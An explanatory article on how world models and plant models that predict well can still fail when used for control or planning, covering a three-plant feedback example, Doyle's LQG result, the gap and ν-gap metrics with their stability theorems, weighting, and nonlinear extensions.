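# Prediction error and decision-relevant error in world models used for acting

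## How can a model that predicts well fail when it is used to act?

A world model predicts what an action will cause. Given an action and the current state of a system, or the latest observation of it, the model returns the next state or observation. Some world models are a few equations that an engineer derived from physics, while others are neural networks trained on video or on recordings of robots or games. A planner chooses actions by comparing the outcomes a world model predicts for them. To look several steps ahead, it feeds the model's outputs back in as the next inputs, producing a multi-step prediction called a rollout.

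Developers usually judge world models by how well they predict recorded data, assuming that better predictions lead to better decisions. *Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) compares two models whose prediction errors differ by about 1 per cent. A planner reached its goal in 97 per cent of attempts with one model and in 37 per cent with the other. Engineers who design control systems for machines and industrial processes have known a version of this problem for decades, and their textbook example is short enough to work through by hand.

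### Plants, controllers and feedback

Control engineers call the real system, such as a motor, a furnace or an aircraft, the plant. The controller sets the plant's input. An open-loop controller applies inputs fixed in advance, whatever the plant does. For example, a heater on a timer runs from six to eight however warm the room is. A closed-loop controller bases each input on the latest measurements. A thermostat does this by switching the heat according to the difference between the room's temperature and a target.

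The thermostat is an example of feedback, which Åström and Murray define in *Feedback Systems* (2008) as a connection of two or more dynamical systems in which each influences the other. They warn that reasoning from cause to effect then becomes circular, so the connected system has to be analysed as a whole. Feedback can make a machine insensitive to disturbances and to variations in its parts, and it can stabilise a system that would be unstable by itself. It can also cause oscillation or runaway when parts that are each stable alone are connected. Delay is a common cause of these problems, so a good thermostat allows for the lag in the heater and temperature sensor by turning the heat off a little before the room reaches the target.

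The example uses a plant's step response, which is its output over time after its input jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there. It also uses the plant's transfer function, a formula for the ratio of output to input. Suppose a motor's speed y obeys dy/dt = −y + 100u, where u is the voltage. Writing s for "take the rate of change" turns this into (s + 1)y = 100u, so the transfer function is 100/(s + 1).

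Replacing s in such a formula with iω, where i is the square root of −1, gives a complex number. Its size is the factor by which the plant magnifies a sine wave of frequency ω, and its angle is the amount by which the output lags behind the input. The poles, which are the values of s that make the denominator zero, describe how the plant moves when left alone. Each pole p contributes a motion proportional to e^(pt), which dies out if the real part of p is negative and grows without limit if it is positive, so a linear system is stable when all its poles have negative real parts.

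### Three plants

Åström and Murray's example, with their numbers filled in, uses these plants:

P1 = 100/(s + 1)

P2 = 100/((s + 1)(0.025s + 1)²)

P3 = 100/(s − 1)

P1 is the motor. P2 is the same motor with two additional lags of 25 milliseconds each, such as a slightly slow sensor and amplifier would add. After a unit step, P1's output climbs towards 100 along the curve 100(1 − e^(−t)), reaching about 63 after one second. P2's output follows almost the same curve. It never differs from P1's by more than about 4.5, and the root-mean-square difference over the first six seconds is about 1.4.

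JuliaControl's *When are two systems similar?*, a tutorial for control software in the Julia programming language, samples P1's response every tenth of a second and adds random noise with a standard deviation of 2. It comments that it would be very difficult to tell which of the two models fits the data better. That is true by eye, but a statistical test designed to choose between exactly these two formulas would nearly always succeed, because the small early discrepancies all have the same sign and add up over sixty samples. An engineer who already has P1 would still have little reason to run such a test, since P1's error on data from P2 is smaller than the noise.

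The simplest controller sets the input equal to the target r minus the measured output y, which engineers call unity feedback. With this controller, the equation for P1 becomes dy/dt = −y + 100(r − y) = −101y + 100r. The closed loop has the transfer function 100/(s + 101) and a single pole at −101. It performs extremely well, since the output settles at 99 per cent of the target with a time constant of about 10 milliseconds.

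For P2 it helps to let the controller multiply the difference r − y by an adjustable gain K, with K = 1 for unity feedback. The closed-loop poles are then the solutions of

(s + 1)(0.025s + 1)² + 100K = 0.

Multiplying out and dividing by 0.000625 gives

s³ + 81s² + 1680s + 1600(1 + 100K) = 0.

The Routh–Hurwitz test determines whether a cubic is stable without solving for its roots. All roots of s³ + a₁s² + a₂s + a₃ have negative real parts exactly when every coefficient is positive and a₁a₂ is greater than a₃. Here a₁a₂ = 81 × 1680 = 136,080, which exceeds a₃ = 1600(1 + 100K) only when K is below about 0.84. Unity feedback (K = 1) is above that limit and gives a pair of roots near 1.46 ± 43.9i, which means an oscillation of about seven cycles per second that doubles in size roughly every half second. In a real machine, the oscillation would grow until something saturated or broke.

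An engineer who tuned the controller on P1 would have had no warning of this. With P1, the closed-loop pole is at −(1 + 100K), so the loop is stable for every positive K, and raising K only makes it faster and more accurate. Optimising on the model therefore pushes K towards the range where the model fails.

P3 shows the reverse. Its equation is dy/dt = y + 100u, with a plus sign where P1 has a minus, and its output after a step is 100(e^t − 1), which grows without limit. In open loop, P1 predicts P3 very badly, with an error of more than 550 two seconds after the step. Under unity feedback, however, P3's equation becomes dy/dt = y + 100(r − y) = −99y + 100r. The closed loops of P1 and P3 are then nearly the same, at 100/(s + 101) and 100/(s + 99), with time constants of 9.9 and 10.1 milliseconds and final values of 0.99 and 1.01 of the target.

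| Plant | Output 2 seconds after a unit step, open loop | Closed loop, K = 0.2 | Closed loop, K = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 86.5 | stable | stable |
| P2 | 85.8 | stable | unstable |
| P3 | 639 | stable | stable |

JuliaControl finds that at K = 0.2, P2 gives a reasonably well-damped response, and the gain can rise more than fourfold before the loop becomes unstable. P1 is thus an adequate model of P2 for a gentle controller but a dangerous one for an aggressive controller. For P3, by contrast, P1 is a dangerous model when the controller is very weak, because feedback stabilises P3 only if K is above 0.01. Below that gain, the loop settles with P1 but runs away with P3. Whether a model is good enough can therefore be judged only for a specified controller, or at least a specified class of controllers.

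A standard open-loop distance, the H-infinity norm of the difference between two systems, gets both comparisons wrong. This norm is the largest factor by which the difference can amplify a sine wave, and by convention it is infinite when the difference is unstable. JuliaControl computes 4.84 for P1 and P2, which is small compared with a steady-state gain of 100, and infinity for P1 and P3. The ν-gap, a distance from 0 to 1 that is small when two systems behave alike under feedback, orders the pairs correctly: it is 0.89 for P1 and P2 and 0.02 for P1 and P3.

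### Why 25 milliseconds matter

The motor by itself takes seconds to respond, so a lag of 25 milliseconds is negligible. Unity feedback makes P1 about a hundred times faster, which shortens the time scale to 10 milliseconds. On that scale, the two 25-millisecond lags that the model neglected are very large and dominate the system's behavior.

A small sine wave in a feedback loop travels from the controller through the plant and back through the measurement. The loop gain is the factor by which one trip multiplies the wave's amplitude. Feedback subtracts the returning wave, so a wave that returns promptly cancels part of itself. If it returns half a cycle late, its sign is reversed, and subtracting it adds to the disturbance. At that frequency, the wave dies away if the loop gain is below one and, in this loop, grows if the gain is above one.

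In P2 the delay reaches half a cycle, or 180 degrees, at 41 radians per second. The motor lags by about 89 degrees at that frequency, and the two small lags add about 46 degrees each. With K = 1 the loop gain there is 1.19. Reducing K to 0.84 lowers the gain to one, the same limit that the Routh–Hurwitz test gave. P1 never lags by more than 90 degrees at any frequency, so it cannot have a half-cycle delay where the loop gain is one or more.

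Little of this shows in the step response, which consists almost entirely of slow motion. At 1 radian per second, P2 differs from P1 by 5 per cent of P1's response. At 41 radians per second it differs by 112 per cent, but there P1 amplifies a sine wave only 2.4 times, compared with 100 times for a constant input, so the discrepancy hardly affects the total. Prediction error would have revealed the fault if the engineer had driven the motor with a sine wave at 41 radians per second, because P1 would have predicted an output twice as large as the real one and a quarter of a cycle too early. The engineer missed the fault by averaging the error over inputs unlike those the controller later produced.

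Åström and Murray derive a condition for how much model error a feedback loop can tolerate at each frequency. Let |T| be the size, at a given frequency, of the closed loop's response from target to output, as designed on the model. The real loop remains stable if the model's relative error stays below 1/|T| at every frequency, provided that the discrepancy between model and plant is stable. For P1 under unity feedback at 41 radians per second, the bound is 109 per cent, and the error of 112 per cent just exceeds it. Exceeding the bound does not prove instability, since a larger error may be harmless in some directions, but the cubic shows that this loop is unstable.

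The model error a controller can tolerate depends on frequency. In a cruise controller that Åström and Murray analyse, the car's response can differ from the model's by at most 87 per cent at about 0.35 radians per second, where the tolerance is smallest. At 5 radians per second, the difference can be five times the model's response. They conclude that a simple model is often sufficient for design if it is accurate near the frequencies where the loop gain is close to one, except for plants with many resonances, whose gain can rise again at higher frequencies.

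Models of real systems tend to be least accurate where aggressive feedback relies on them. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare say that plant models are commonly quite accurate at low frequencies but deteriorate at high ones, where stray physical effects, nonlinearities and changes over time become significant. More data of the same kind does not necessarily help. FBSwiki's *Robust Performance*, the companion page to Åström and Murray's chapter on the subject, distinguishes uncertainty about a model's parameter values from unmodelled dynamics, which are behaviour the model leaves out. P3 differs from P1 in the value of one parameter, but P2 contains lags that no setting of P1's two parameters can reproduce, so fitting P1 more precisely to slow step tests would never remove the danger.

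### From controllers to planners

A planner with a learned world model resembles the engineer with P1. Someone trains the model on recordings, checks its accuracy on other recordings, and then gives it to the planner to choose new actions. Passive prediction error is the model's average prediction error on data for which the planner under test did not choose the actions. Decision-relevant error is the part of the model's error that can change which action the planner chooses or whether the result is acceptable.

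A model with small prediction errors can still lead a planner to choose the wrong action if those errors change which action looks best. Suppose two routes actually take 10 and 12 minutes. One model predicts 15 and 17 minutes. It is wrong by 5 minutes on each route, but a planner using it still picks the faster one. Another model predicts 11.5 and 11 minutes. Its average error is only 1.25 minutes, but the planner picks the slower route and loses 2 minutes. This loss is called regret, the value lost by taking the chosen action or policy instead of the best available one. The first model's error does matter if there is a deadline of 14 minutes, because the planner then rules out both routes even though either would meet the deadline.

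Passive and decision-relevant error come apart in four ways:

- Feedback amplifies errors: a discrepancy too small to notice in a recording can grow on each trip round a closed loop, as it does in P2.
- The planner leaves the recorded data: it tries actions and reaches states that are rare or absent in the recordings, where a low average error is no evidence of accuracy.
- Search selects errors: among many candidate plans, the one with the best predicted outcome is often one about which the model is too optimistic.
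- Many errors do not touch the decision: a model can be badly wrong about things that have no bearing on which action is best.

With the first three, a model can have low passive error and still fail when it is used to act. The fourth can also make a sound model look bad, so a buyer or developer who ranks models by total error may discard the better one.

Wang and colleagues isolated the fourth in a deliberately small world. An agent on an 8 × 8 grid has 60 steps to pick up a key, open a door in a wall and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe the state. Six matter to the task: the positions of the agent and the key, whether the agent carries the key, and whether the door is open. The other six are irrelevant to it: a colour that stays fixed during each attempt, a light that blinks at every step, and the coordinates of two wandering objects. The planner uses the world model to predict the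 end state of every possible sequence of a few moves (four, in the main comparison) and scores each one. It then carries out the first move of the best sequence in the actual grid, observes the result and plans again.

Each world model in the main comparison applies the true rules of the grid and then adds random noise to its prediction. Each noisy prediction is the input for the next step, so errors accumulate over the rollout. The experimenters controlled how much noise went to the six variables that matter and how much to the scenery. Two of the models had almost the same total error, 0.151 and 0.152. In the first, all the noise fell on the scenery, and the planner succeeded in 97 per cent of attempts, the same rate as with a noiseless model. In the second, most of the error fell on the variables that matter, and success dropped to 37 per cent. In the run of the second model that the paper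 illustrates, the agent never picks up the key and runs out of time.

Small errors did no harm, even on the important variables. The planner rounds predicted positions to whole grid cells before scoring them, which usually removes a displacement of less than half a cell. Once the noise grew beyond that, the planner began to look up the value of the wrong cell, especially near the key, where neighbouring cells differ least in value, and its success rate fell sharply. Changing the task can also change which errors matter. In a second task on the same grid, the fixed colour, which was irrelevant in the first, determines which of two goals is correct. The models' ranking reversed between the tasks, although their total error stayed the same.

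The experiment establishes cause and effect clearly because its designers knew in advance which variables mattered and built a planner that uses only those. This also limits the evidence, because no one can list the relevant variables for a model that predicts camera images, and a planner using such a model may well respond to details that should be irrelevant.

The three plants show another problem with measuring error variable by variable. P1 and P2 each have a single output, and all of it is relevant. A score restricted to relevant variables would still have rated P1 an excellent model of P2, because the recorded steps contained so little fast motion. Wang and colleagues limit their measure to comparing models whose errors have the same structure. They note that it is not sufficient for comparing a model with a steady bias to one with random noise, or for assessing errors on rare events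 that decide the outcome. Decision-relevant error depends on the task's variables, the inputs the controller or planner will generate, and how errors accumulate once it acts.

### What "safe" can mean

Writers on control and planning use at least three standards to judge whether a result is acceptable, of which stability is the oldest. Åström and Murray describe a closed loop as stable if bounded disturbances give bounded errors. This standard doesn't specify how large those errors can be.

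A constraint sets an explicit limit, such as that the temperature must stay below a given value, the vehicle must stay out of the other lane, or the probability of a collision must stay below some small figure. A stable system can still violate a constraint. At K = 0.8, P2 is stable by the Routh–Hurwitz test, but when the target jumps from 0 to 1, the output rises to about 1.84 and oscillates for several seconds before settling near 0.99. If the machine broke at an output of 1.5, this stable loop would break it within a tenth of a second.

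A floor on value is the type of requirement that suits planners best. The plan the agent carries out must achieve at least a stated level of performance, or its regret must not exceed a stated amount. In the first grid task, nothing can explode and no cell is forbidden, so an agent that wanders without the key fails only by this standard. In the second task, the wrong goal is a terminal hazard, so misjudging one colour can end the attempt. A floor on average value may still allow that outcome if it is rare enough, while a rule that the agent must never enter the hazard does not.

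## What does the gap metric measure, and what does it guarantee?

A controller can be optimal for its model and still fail when the real plant differs from that model by less than one per cent. Control engineers ran into this problem after 1960, when they began to calculate controllers from models instead of tuning them with charts and rules. Gevers, in *Modelling, Identification and Control*, recalls that designers treated the model as if it were the true system and largely abandoned two older safeguards, the gain margin and the phase margin. The gain margin is the factor by which the loop gain can change before the loop becomes unstable, and the phase margin is the amount of phase lag that can be added before it does.

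A popular method of the period, linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, assumes a linear model with Gaussian noise. It finds the controller with the lowest average cost, where the cost is a sum of squared deviations and squared inputs. The controller consists of a Kalman filter, which estimates the plant's internal state from noisy measurements, and a feedback law that acts on the estimate. A controller that can measure the whole state directly needs no filter, and its loop always has a phase margin of at least 60 degrees and tolerates gain changes of up to a factor of two. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that there are no guaranteed margins once the filter is in the loop.

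Doyle proved this with an unstable plant that has only two state variables. The model is exact except that the real actuator is m times as strong as the designer assumed. The loop is unstable whenever m exceeds 1 + 1/(df), where f = 2 + √(4 + q), d = 2 + √(4 + σ), q is the weight on deviations in the cost, and σ is the intensity of the noise that drives the plant. With q = σ = 1, an actuator 5.6 per cent too strong makes the loop unstable. With q = σ = 10,000, an actuator 0.01 per cent too strong or 1 per cent too weak does so. Engineers had often chosen such settings, with little weight on control effort and a high assumed noise, because they believed this made a design less sensitive.

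Small errors can also combine across several inputs. In *Robust Control, H∞, ν and Glover-McFarlane*, Bernhardsson and Åström design a controller for a model of a distillation column with two inputs and two outputs. In the model, each output follows its target smoothly without disturbing the other. If one valve passes 20 per cent more than in the model and the other 20 per cent less, the same controller produces a 500 per cent overshoot.

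An engineer therefore needs to know how far the real plant is from the model and how much distance a given loop can tolerate, both on the same scale. The gap metric and its successor, the ν-gap, measure the distance, and the stability margin b measures the tolerance.

### A plant as a set of signal pairs

The simplest plants only multiply: y = pu, for some constant gain p. On a chart with u across and y up, the pairs (u, y) that such a plant allows form a straight line through the origin. Mathematicians call this set of pairs the plant's graph. The gap between two such plants, with gains p and p′, is the sine of the angle between their lines, a picture that Sala, in *ν-gap metric*, uses to introduce the subject:

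gap = |p − p′| / (√(1 + p²) √(1 + p′²))

Gains of 100 and 110 give two nearly vertical lines and a gap of 0.0009. Gains of 0 and 10 give a gap of 0.995, although each pair differs by 10. This makes sense for systems used in feedback, because unity feedback turns a gain p into p/(1 + p). Gains of 100 and 110 become 0.990 and 0.991, while 0 and 10 become 0 and 0.909.

For a plant that changes over time, u and y are whole signals. The graph contains every pair in which y is the plant's response to u from rest and both signals have finite energy, meaning that the integral of each signal's square is finite. A stable plant has such a pair for every finite-energy input. An unstable plant has one only for inputs that keep its output from growing without bound. Leaving out the other inputs loses nothing important, because they cannot persist under a stabilising controller.

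In the three-plant example, the motor P1 obeys dy/dt = −y + 100u, so producing an output y requires the input u = (dy/dt + y)/100. Its unstable counterpart P3 obeys dy/dt = y + 100u and requires u = (dy/dt − y)/100. These inputs differ by y/50, so every input-output pair in P1's graph has a neighbour in P3's graph with the same output and an input only that far away. In a step test, both plants receive the same input and their outputs separate without limit. A controller works more nearly in reverse, supplying whatever input the desired output requires.

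The general definition uses orthogonal projection, the operation that replaces any pair of signals with the nearest pair in a graph. If Π and Π′ are the projections onto the graphs of P and P′, then, as Young (1998), in *Some Function-Theoretic Issues in Feedback Stabilisation*, sets out,

gap(P, P′) = ‖Π − Π′‖

where the double bars denote the largest size that Π − Π′ can give to a pair of signals of size 1. An equivalent recipe is to take a pair of size 1 from one graph, find its distance to the other graph, and choose the worst pair, starting from either graph. For P1 and P3 the calculation above shows that this distance is at most 0.02. Subtracting their responses gives infinity.

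### From operator theory to control

Béla Szőkefalvi-Nagy in 1946, and Mark Krein and Mark Krasnoselskii in 1947, independently introduced the gap in pure mathematics to study how linear operators, such as those in differential equations, respond to small changes. George Zames and Ahmed El-Sakkary brought it to control engineers at a conference in 1980. In the published paper, *Unstable Systems and Feedback* (1981), they showed that a feedback loop can tolerate exactly those open-loop uncertainties that are small in the gap.

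Mathukumalli Vidyasagar proposed a closely related distance, the graph metric, in 1984. Tryphon Georgiou found a practical way to compute the gap in 1988. Both distances start by writing the plant as a ratio P = N/M of two stable transfer functions with no common factors, scaled so that |N|² + |M|² = 1 at every frequency. For P3 this gives

N = 100/(s + 100.005), M = (s − 1)/(s + 100.005)

where 100.005 is the square root of 10,001. Both parts are stable, because the unstable pole of P3 has become a zero of M. The factors of P1 are the same except that M has s + 1 on top. An engineer can now subtract the factors of the two plants, even though subtracting the plants themselves is useless, and the largest difference is again 0.02.

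Georgiou's formula allows for the fact that different pairs of factors can describe the same graph. It multiplies the factors of one plant by a stable transfer function Q, chosen to bring them as close as possible to the factors of the other:

smallest value over Q of ‖(M, N) − (M′, N′)Q‖

The norm is the H-infinity norm. The gap is the larger of the two values obtained by taking the plants in each order. Vidyasagar's graph metric is the same except that Q may not amplify any signal.

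Georgiou and Smith (1990), in *Optimal robustness in the gap metric*, then solved the problem of finding the controller that tolerates the largest gap. At about the same time, Keith Glover and Duncan McFarlane developed a closely related theory and turned it into a design method called H-infinity loop shaping. Vinnicombe (1993), in *Frequency domain uncertainty and the graph topology*, introduced the ν-gap, which is never larger than the gap and can be computed from the plants' frequency responses. Lanzon and Papageorgiou (2009) recount that the ν-gap was based partly on an observation by Glover. The small-gain theorem proves a loop stable when the gain around it is below one, but it normally requires a stable perturbation. Glover noticed that it also covers unstable perturbations if the engineer keeps count of the unstable poles.

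### The margin b and the ν-gap

For a plant P with one input and one output and a controller C that stabilises it under negative feedback, the stability margin is

b(P, C) = smallest value over ω of |1 + PC| / (√(1 + |P|²) √(1 + |C|²))

with P and C evaluated at iω. If C does not stabilise P, b is zero. Its largest possible value is 1. The reciprocal 1/b is the greatest factor by which the loop amplifies disturbances entering at the plant's input and output, with the resulting signals measured at the same two places.

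For P1 under unity feedback, the expression under the minimum is the square root of (10,201 + ω²)/(2(10,001 + ω²)). It falls from 0.714 at zero frequency towards 1/√2 at high frequencies, so b = 0.707. Bernhardsson and Åström show that the gain margin is at least (1 + b)/(1 − b), which is 5.8 here, and that the phase margin is at least 2 arcsin b, which is 90 degrees. The largest b that any controller can achieve for P1 is 0.711, with a constant gain of 0.99, so unity feedback is close to the most robust choice by this measure.

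The ν-gap between two such plants is

δν(P, P′) = largest value over ω of |P − P′| / (√(1 + |P|²) √(1 + |P′|²))

provided that a winding-number condition holds. If the condition fails, δν is 1. The fraction is the same one that gave the sine of an angle for constant gains, now computed at each frequency.

The condition is necessary because a change that makes a plant unstable can barely alter its frequency response. The frequency responses of 1/(s + 1) and 1/(s + 1) + 0.01/(s − 1) never differ by more than 0.01, but the added term contains a motion that grows like e^t if the controller does nothing. Young notes that without the condition, every stable plant has unstable plants arbitrarily close to it.

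*Data-Driven Estimation of Vinnicombe metric* (Guerrero, Sandberg and Rojas, 2026) states the condition as a count of zeros for plants sampled at discrete times. For the continuous-time plants here, it requires 1 + P(−s)P(s) and 1 + P(−s)P′(s) to have the same number of zeros with positive real part. An engineer can count these zeros from how many times a plotted curve winds around a point, which gives the condition its name. In the example just given, the counts are one and two, so the ν-gap is 1. For P1 and P3, both counts are one, with zeros at about 100 and at 101. These plants meet the condition although only P3 is unstable, because their high gain makes the difference between them easy to control.

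P1 and P3 satisfy the condition. For this pair, |P − P′| = 200/(1 + ω²), and the fraction simplifies to 200/(10,001 + ω²), which is largest at zero frequency and gives a ν-gap of 0.020. P1 and P2, the motor with the two neglected lags, also satisfy the condition. Their fraction peaks near 66 radians per second, where P1 multiplies a sine wave by 1.5 and delays it by 89 degrees, while P2 multiplies it by 0.41 and delays it by 207 degrees. The ν-gap is the value at that peak, 0.888. The H-infinity norms that JuliaControl computed rank P2 and P3 in the opposite order.

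Guerrero and colleagues also interpret the fraction in the ν-gap geometrically. A sphere of diameter 1 rests on the complex plane at zero. A straight line from each value P(iω) to the top of the sphere crosses the sphere at one other point, the projection of that value. The fraction is the straight-line distance between two projections. Very large values all project near the top, whatever their direction. At low frequencies P1 is near 100 and P3 is near −100, so they are about 200 apart on the plane, but their projections are only about 0.02 apart.

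The margin b is a distance on the same sphere. A loop is on the verge of oscillating by itself when 1 + PC = 0, or P = −1/C. The fraction in the formula for b is the distance between the projections of P and −1/C, so b is the smallest such distance over all frequencies. If an error moves the plant by less than b at every frequency, the plant cannot reach −1/C. The winding-number condition excludes changes that introduce an uncontrolled unstable motion without moving the curve.

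### What the theorems guarantee

By the main stability theorem, a controller C designed on a model P stabilises every plant within a ν-gap of β from P if and only if the stability margin b(P, C) is greater than β. If an engineer knows only that the real plant is within that distance, a margin above β guarantees that C stabilises it. If the margin is β or less, C fails to stabilise at least one plant in that range. The same theorem holds with the gap in place of the ν-gap.

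The stability theorem for Vinnicombe's ν-gap also has a converse for a fixed plant P. For any β below the largest margin that a controller can achieve on P, a plant P′ is stable with every controller whose margin on P exceeds β if and only if δν(P, P′) is at most β. The gap metric lacks this property, because it can exceed β for a plant that all those controllers stabilise. Young calls the ν-gap the best possible metric in this sense, since it is the smallest one for which the stability theorem holds.

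Unity feedback on P1 has a margin of 0.707, so the theorem guarantees that it also stabilises P3, which is 0.020 from P1. The theorem gives no guarantee for P2, which is 0.888 from P1, and unity feedback on P2 is unstable. A more cautious controller would not have guaranteed stability for P2 either, because in these units no controller for P1 has a margin above 0.711.

A further inequality limits how much margin the loop loses when the real plant replaces the model:

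arcsin b(P′, C) ≥ arcsin b(P, C) − arcsin δν(P, P′)

The arcsines convert straight-line distances on the sphere into angles, which can be added along its surface. The margin on P1 corresponds to 45 degrees and the distance between P1 and P3 to 1.1 degrees, so the margin on P3 must be at least sin(43.9°) = 0.693. Its actual value is 0.700. Vinnicombe proved that no larger value can be guaranteed from the margin on P1 and the distance alone.

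The margin can shrink by less than the inequality allows. In an example from the documentation of MathWorks' *gapmetric*, a function that computes both distances, the loop has a margin of 0.196 on the model, and the gap between the model and a second plant is 0.139. The inequality guarantees a margin of about 0.058 on the second plant, but the actual margin is about 0.100.

Errors in the controller count too. Engineers often simplify a controller before building it, or run it on hardware that reproduces it only approximately. If C is the intended controller and C′ is the actual one, arcsin δν(C, C′) is also subtracted from the right-hand side. Georgiou and Smith calculated the smallest combination of plant and controller error, measured in the gap, that can destabilise a loop.

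Papageorgiou and Lanzon, in *Distance Measures, Robust Stability Conditions and Robust Performance Guarantees*, also derive a bound on performance. If δν is below b, the loop's combined response to disturbances at the plant's input and output changes by at most δν/(bb′), where b′ is the margin on the new plant. For P1 and P3 under unity feedback, this bound is 0.040, and the actual difference between the two loops is almost that large. A small ν-gap therefore limits the change in every closed-loop response, whereas P2's good fit to a step test did not limit the change in any of them.

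The gap, the graph metric and the ν-gap give different distances between plants, but they share a topology, so they agree on which sequences of plants converge. In this topology, Vidyasagar's graph topology, a sequence converges to P exactly when every controller that stabilises P eventually stabilises the plants in the sequence too, and its closed-loop responses converge to those with P. If the two lags in P2 shrink from 25 milliseconds to 1, the ν-gap to P1 falls from 0.888 to 0.17, and it goes to zero as the lags do.

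Young describes the graph topology as the coarsest one for which stabilisation by any controller is a robust property. "Coarsest" means that it counts as many sequences of plants as possible as convergent. Any other topology with the same robustness would separate some plants that behave almost identically under feedback. Brinsmead (2002) notes that, for linear systems, it is also the coarsest topology in which performance is robust along with stability. The topology determines which sequences of plants converge, but not how much a particular distance, such as 0.5, matters.

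### Why the answer depends on weighting

A gentler controller exposes the difficulty. With the gain reduced from 1 to 0.2, P2 is stable and well damped. One would expect the guarantee to come back, since the controller is less aggressive. Instead, the margin on P1 falls. The formula for b now has its minimum at zero frequency:

b = √(441 / (1.04 × 10,001)) = 0.206

The ν-gap between P1 and P2 is still 0.888, because it does not depend on the controller. The theorem's condition fails by more than before, so the theorem still guarantees nothing.

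With a gain of 0.2, the value to avoid is −1/0.2 = −5. P1 comes closest to it on the sphere at zero frequency, where P1 equals 100 and the distance is 0.206. The plant 100/(s − 20) has a steady-state gain of −5, and its ν-gap from P1 is also 0.206. A feedback gain of 0.2 puts this plant's closed-loop pole at zero, on the boundary of instability. The controller is too weak for a motor with a fast runaway motion, and in these units that motor is much closer to P1 than P2 is.

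The problem doesn't require those units. The formula for each graph combines an input and an output into a single size, so a unit of input counts as much as a unit of output. If the engineer measured speed in units five times as large, the plant's gain would fall from 100 to 20, and both b and the gap would change even though the loop would be physically the same. The same happens if the engineer counts the controller's gain of 0.2 as part of the plant, which makes the controller 1, the model 20/(s + 1), and the real plant 0.2 times P2.

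On this scale, the expression for b is the square root of (441 + ω²)/(2(401 + ω²)), which has a lower limit of 0.707. The ν-gap between the two scaled plants peaks at 0.523 near 30 radians per second, and the winding-number condition holds. This distance is below the margin of 0.707, so the guarantee applies again. By the arcsine inequality, the margin on the scaled P2 is at least 0.233, and the actual value is 0.339.

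| Loop designed on P1 | b | ν-gap to P2 | ν-gap to P3 | Guarantee for P2 | P2 in fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain 1 | 0.707 | 0.888 | 0.020 | no | unstable |
| Gain 0.2 in the controller | 0.206 | 0.888 | 0.020 | no | stable |
| Gain 0.2 moved into the plant | 0.707 | 0.523 | 0.100 | yes | stable |

Rescaling can even reverse which of two plants is nearer to P1. The fast runaway motor 100/(s − 20) is 0.206 from P1 in the original units but 0.742 after scaling, which makes it farther from P1 than P2 is. Rescaling leaves the topology unchanged, but it changes the distances that an engineer compares.

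The *Mu Analysis and Synthesis Toolbox* documentation therefore advises designers to introduce weighting functions before using either gap in a design. In H-infinity loop shaping, these weights can vary with frequency. The designer multiplies the plant P by W1 at its input and W2 at its output until W2PW1 has the desired loop gain, usually high at low frequencies for accuracy and low at high frequencies, where the model is poor. An optimisation then finds the controller with the largest b for this shaped plant, without a trial-and-error search over the margin. The designer attaches the weights to that controller and connects it to the original plant. If even the largest b is small, the requested performance is incompatible with robustness, and the designer has to choose different weights.

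Tan, Marquez and Chen show how much the weights can matter in *Operating Point Selection in Multimodel Controller Design*. They linearise a chemical reactor at three operating points, the middle one unstable. Without weights, the gap from the middle model to each of the others is 1, which suggests that the reactor needs several controllers. With weights, the gaps between the three models are between 0.35 and 0.47, and the best margins are between 0.54 and 0.69. A single controller then covers the whole range, and in their simulations each of the three candidate controllers tracked its targets well. Tan and colleagues note that because the distance depends on the weights, it is hard to judge how far apart two models are without already knowing what closed-loop performance is achievable.

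The weights encode the intended loop gain at each frequency, which depends on the controller, so the engineer cannot compute one distance between a model and reality and reuse it for every purpose. An unweighted ν-gap still measures a difference relevant to feedback, but for feedback with gains near 1 in whatever units the engineer chose.

### What a worst-case guarantee costs

Even with sensible weights, the guarantee covers only part of the range in which a loop works. With the feedback gain K moved into the plant, as above, b for P1 stays at 0.707 for every K up to 1. The ν-gap between the scaled P1 and P2 grows with K and passes 0.707 just below K = 0.4. The loop with P2 stays stable up to K = 0.84, so an engineer who required the guarantee would give up more than half of the usable gain.

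The theorem is this conservative because its guarantee covers every plant within the stated distance, including plants with faults that the engineer could rule out. An engineer who has seen the motor coast to a halt knows that it has no runaway motion, but a guarantee based only on b and the ν-gap still has to allow for it.

Åström and Murray's relative-error condition uses such knowledge by requiring a stable discrepancy between model and plant. It certifies P2 at K = 0.8, twice the gain that the ν-gap allows and close to the real limit. The condition does not apply to P3, because the discrepancy between P1 and P3 is unstable. Papageorgiou and Lanzon generalise this approach by defining a separate distance and a matching margin for each way the error might enter, such as an error added to the plant's output or one that multiplies its input. Each pair has its own stability theorem, and the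 ν-gap is the distance for errors that may enter anywhere.

Comparing the model error with the clearance at each frequency can also make the test less conservative, since the largest error and the smallest clearance may occur at different frequencies. The unscaled loop with a gain of 0.2 still fails this test, because at 40 radians per second the distance between P1 and P2 is 0.65 and the loop's clearance is only 0.41.

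Engineers have used the method despite its caution. Papageorgiou and Lanzon report several experimental controllers designed using the work of Georgiou, Smith and Vinnicombe, including a Harrier aircraft controller that passed its flight tests. The designers gave up some performance in exchange for a guarantee about every linear plant within a known distance of the model, including plants that nobody had thought to simulate. The guarantee covers stability and the size of closed-loop responses. It does not by itself ensure that a temperature or a position stays within a fixed limit, and it depends on the engineer having a trustworthy upper bound on the distance between the model and the real plant, whose exact equations are unknown.

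## Can the gap be used for nonlinear systems and for models learned from data?

The stability theorem assumes that systems are linear, but few real systems are exactly linear. And when a system's equations are unknown, the distance to it has to be estimated from measurements. Control theorists have made progress on both problems, though more on the first.

### Nonlinear plants

Georgiou and Smith extended the gap to nonlinear plants in 1997, and James, Smith and Vinnicombe developed the theory further in 2005. A nonlinear plant still has a graph of input-output pairs, but the sum of two pairs may not be in the graph. The graph is then not a subspace, so the linear definition of the gap, which uses orthogonal projections onto subspaces, no longer applies.

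French and Bian describe a replacement for them in *A biased approach to nonlinear robust stability and performance*. It uses maps that assign a pair in the plant's graph to each pair in the model's graph. The maps must be causal, so their output up to any moment depends only on the signals up to that moment. The distance a map moves each pair is measured as a fraction of that pair's size, and the largest such fraction is the map's value. The gap from model to plant is the smallest value any causal map can achieve. For linear plants, it equals the old gap whenever the old gap is below 1.

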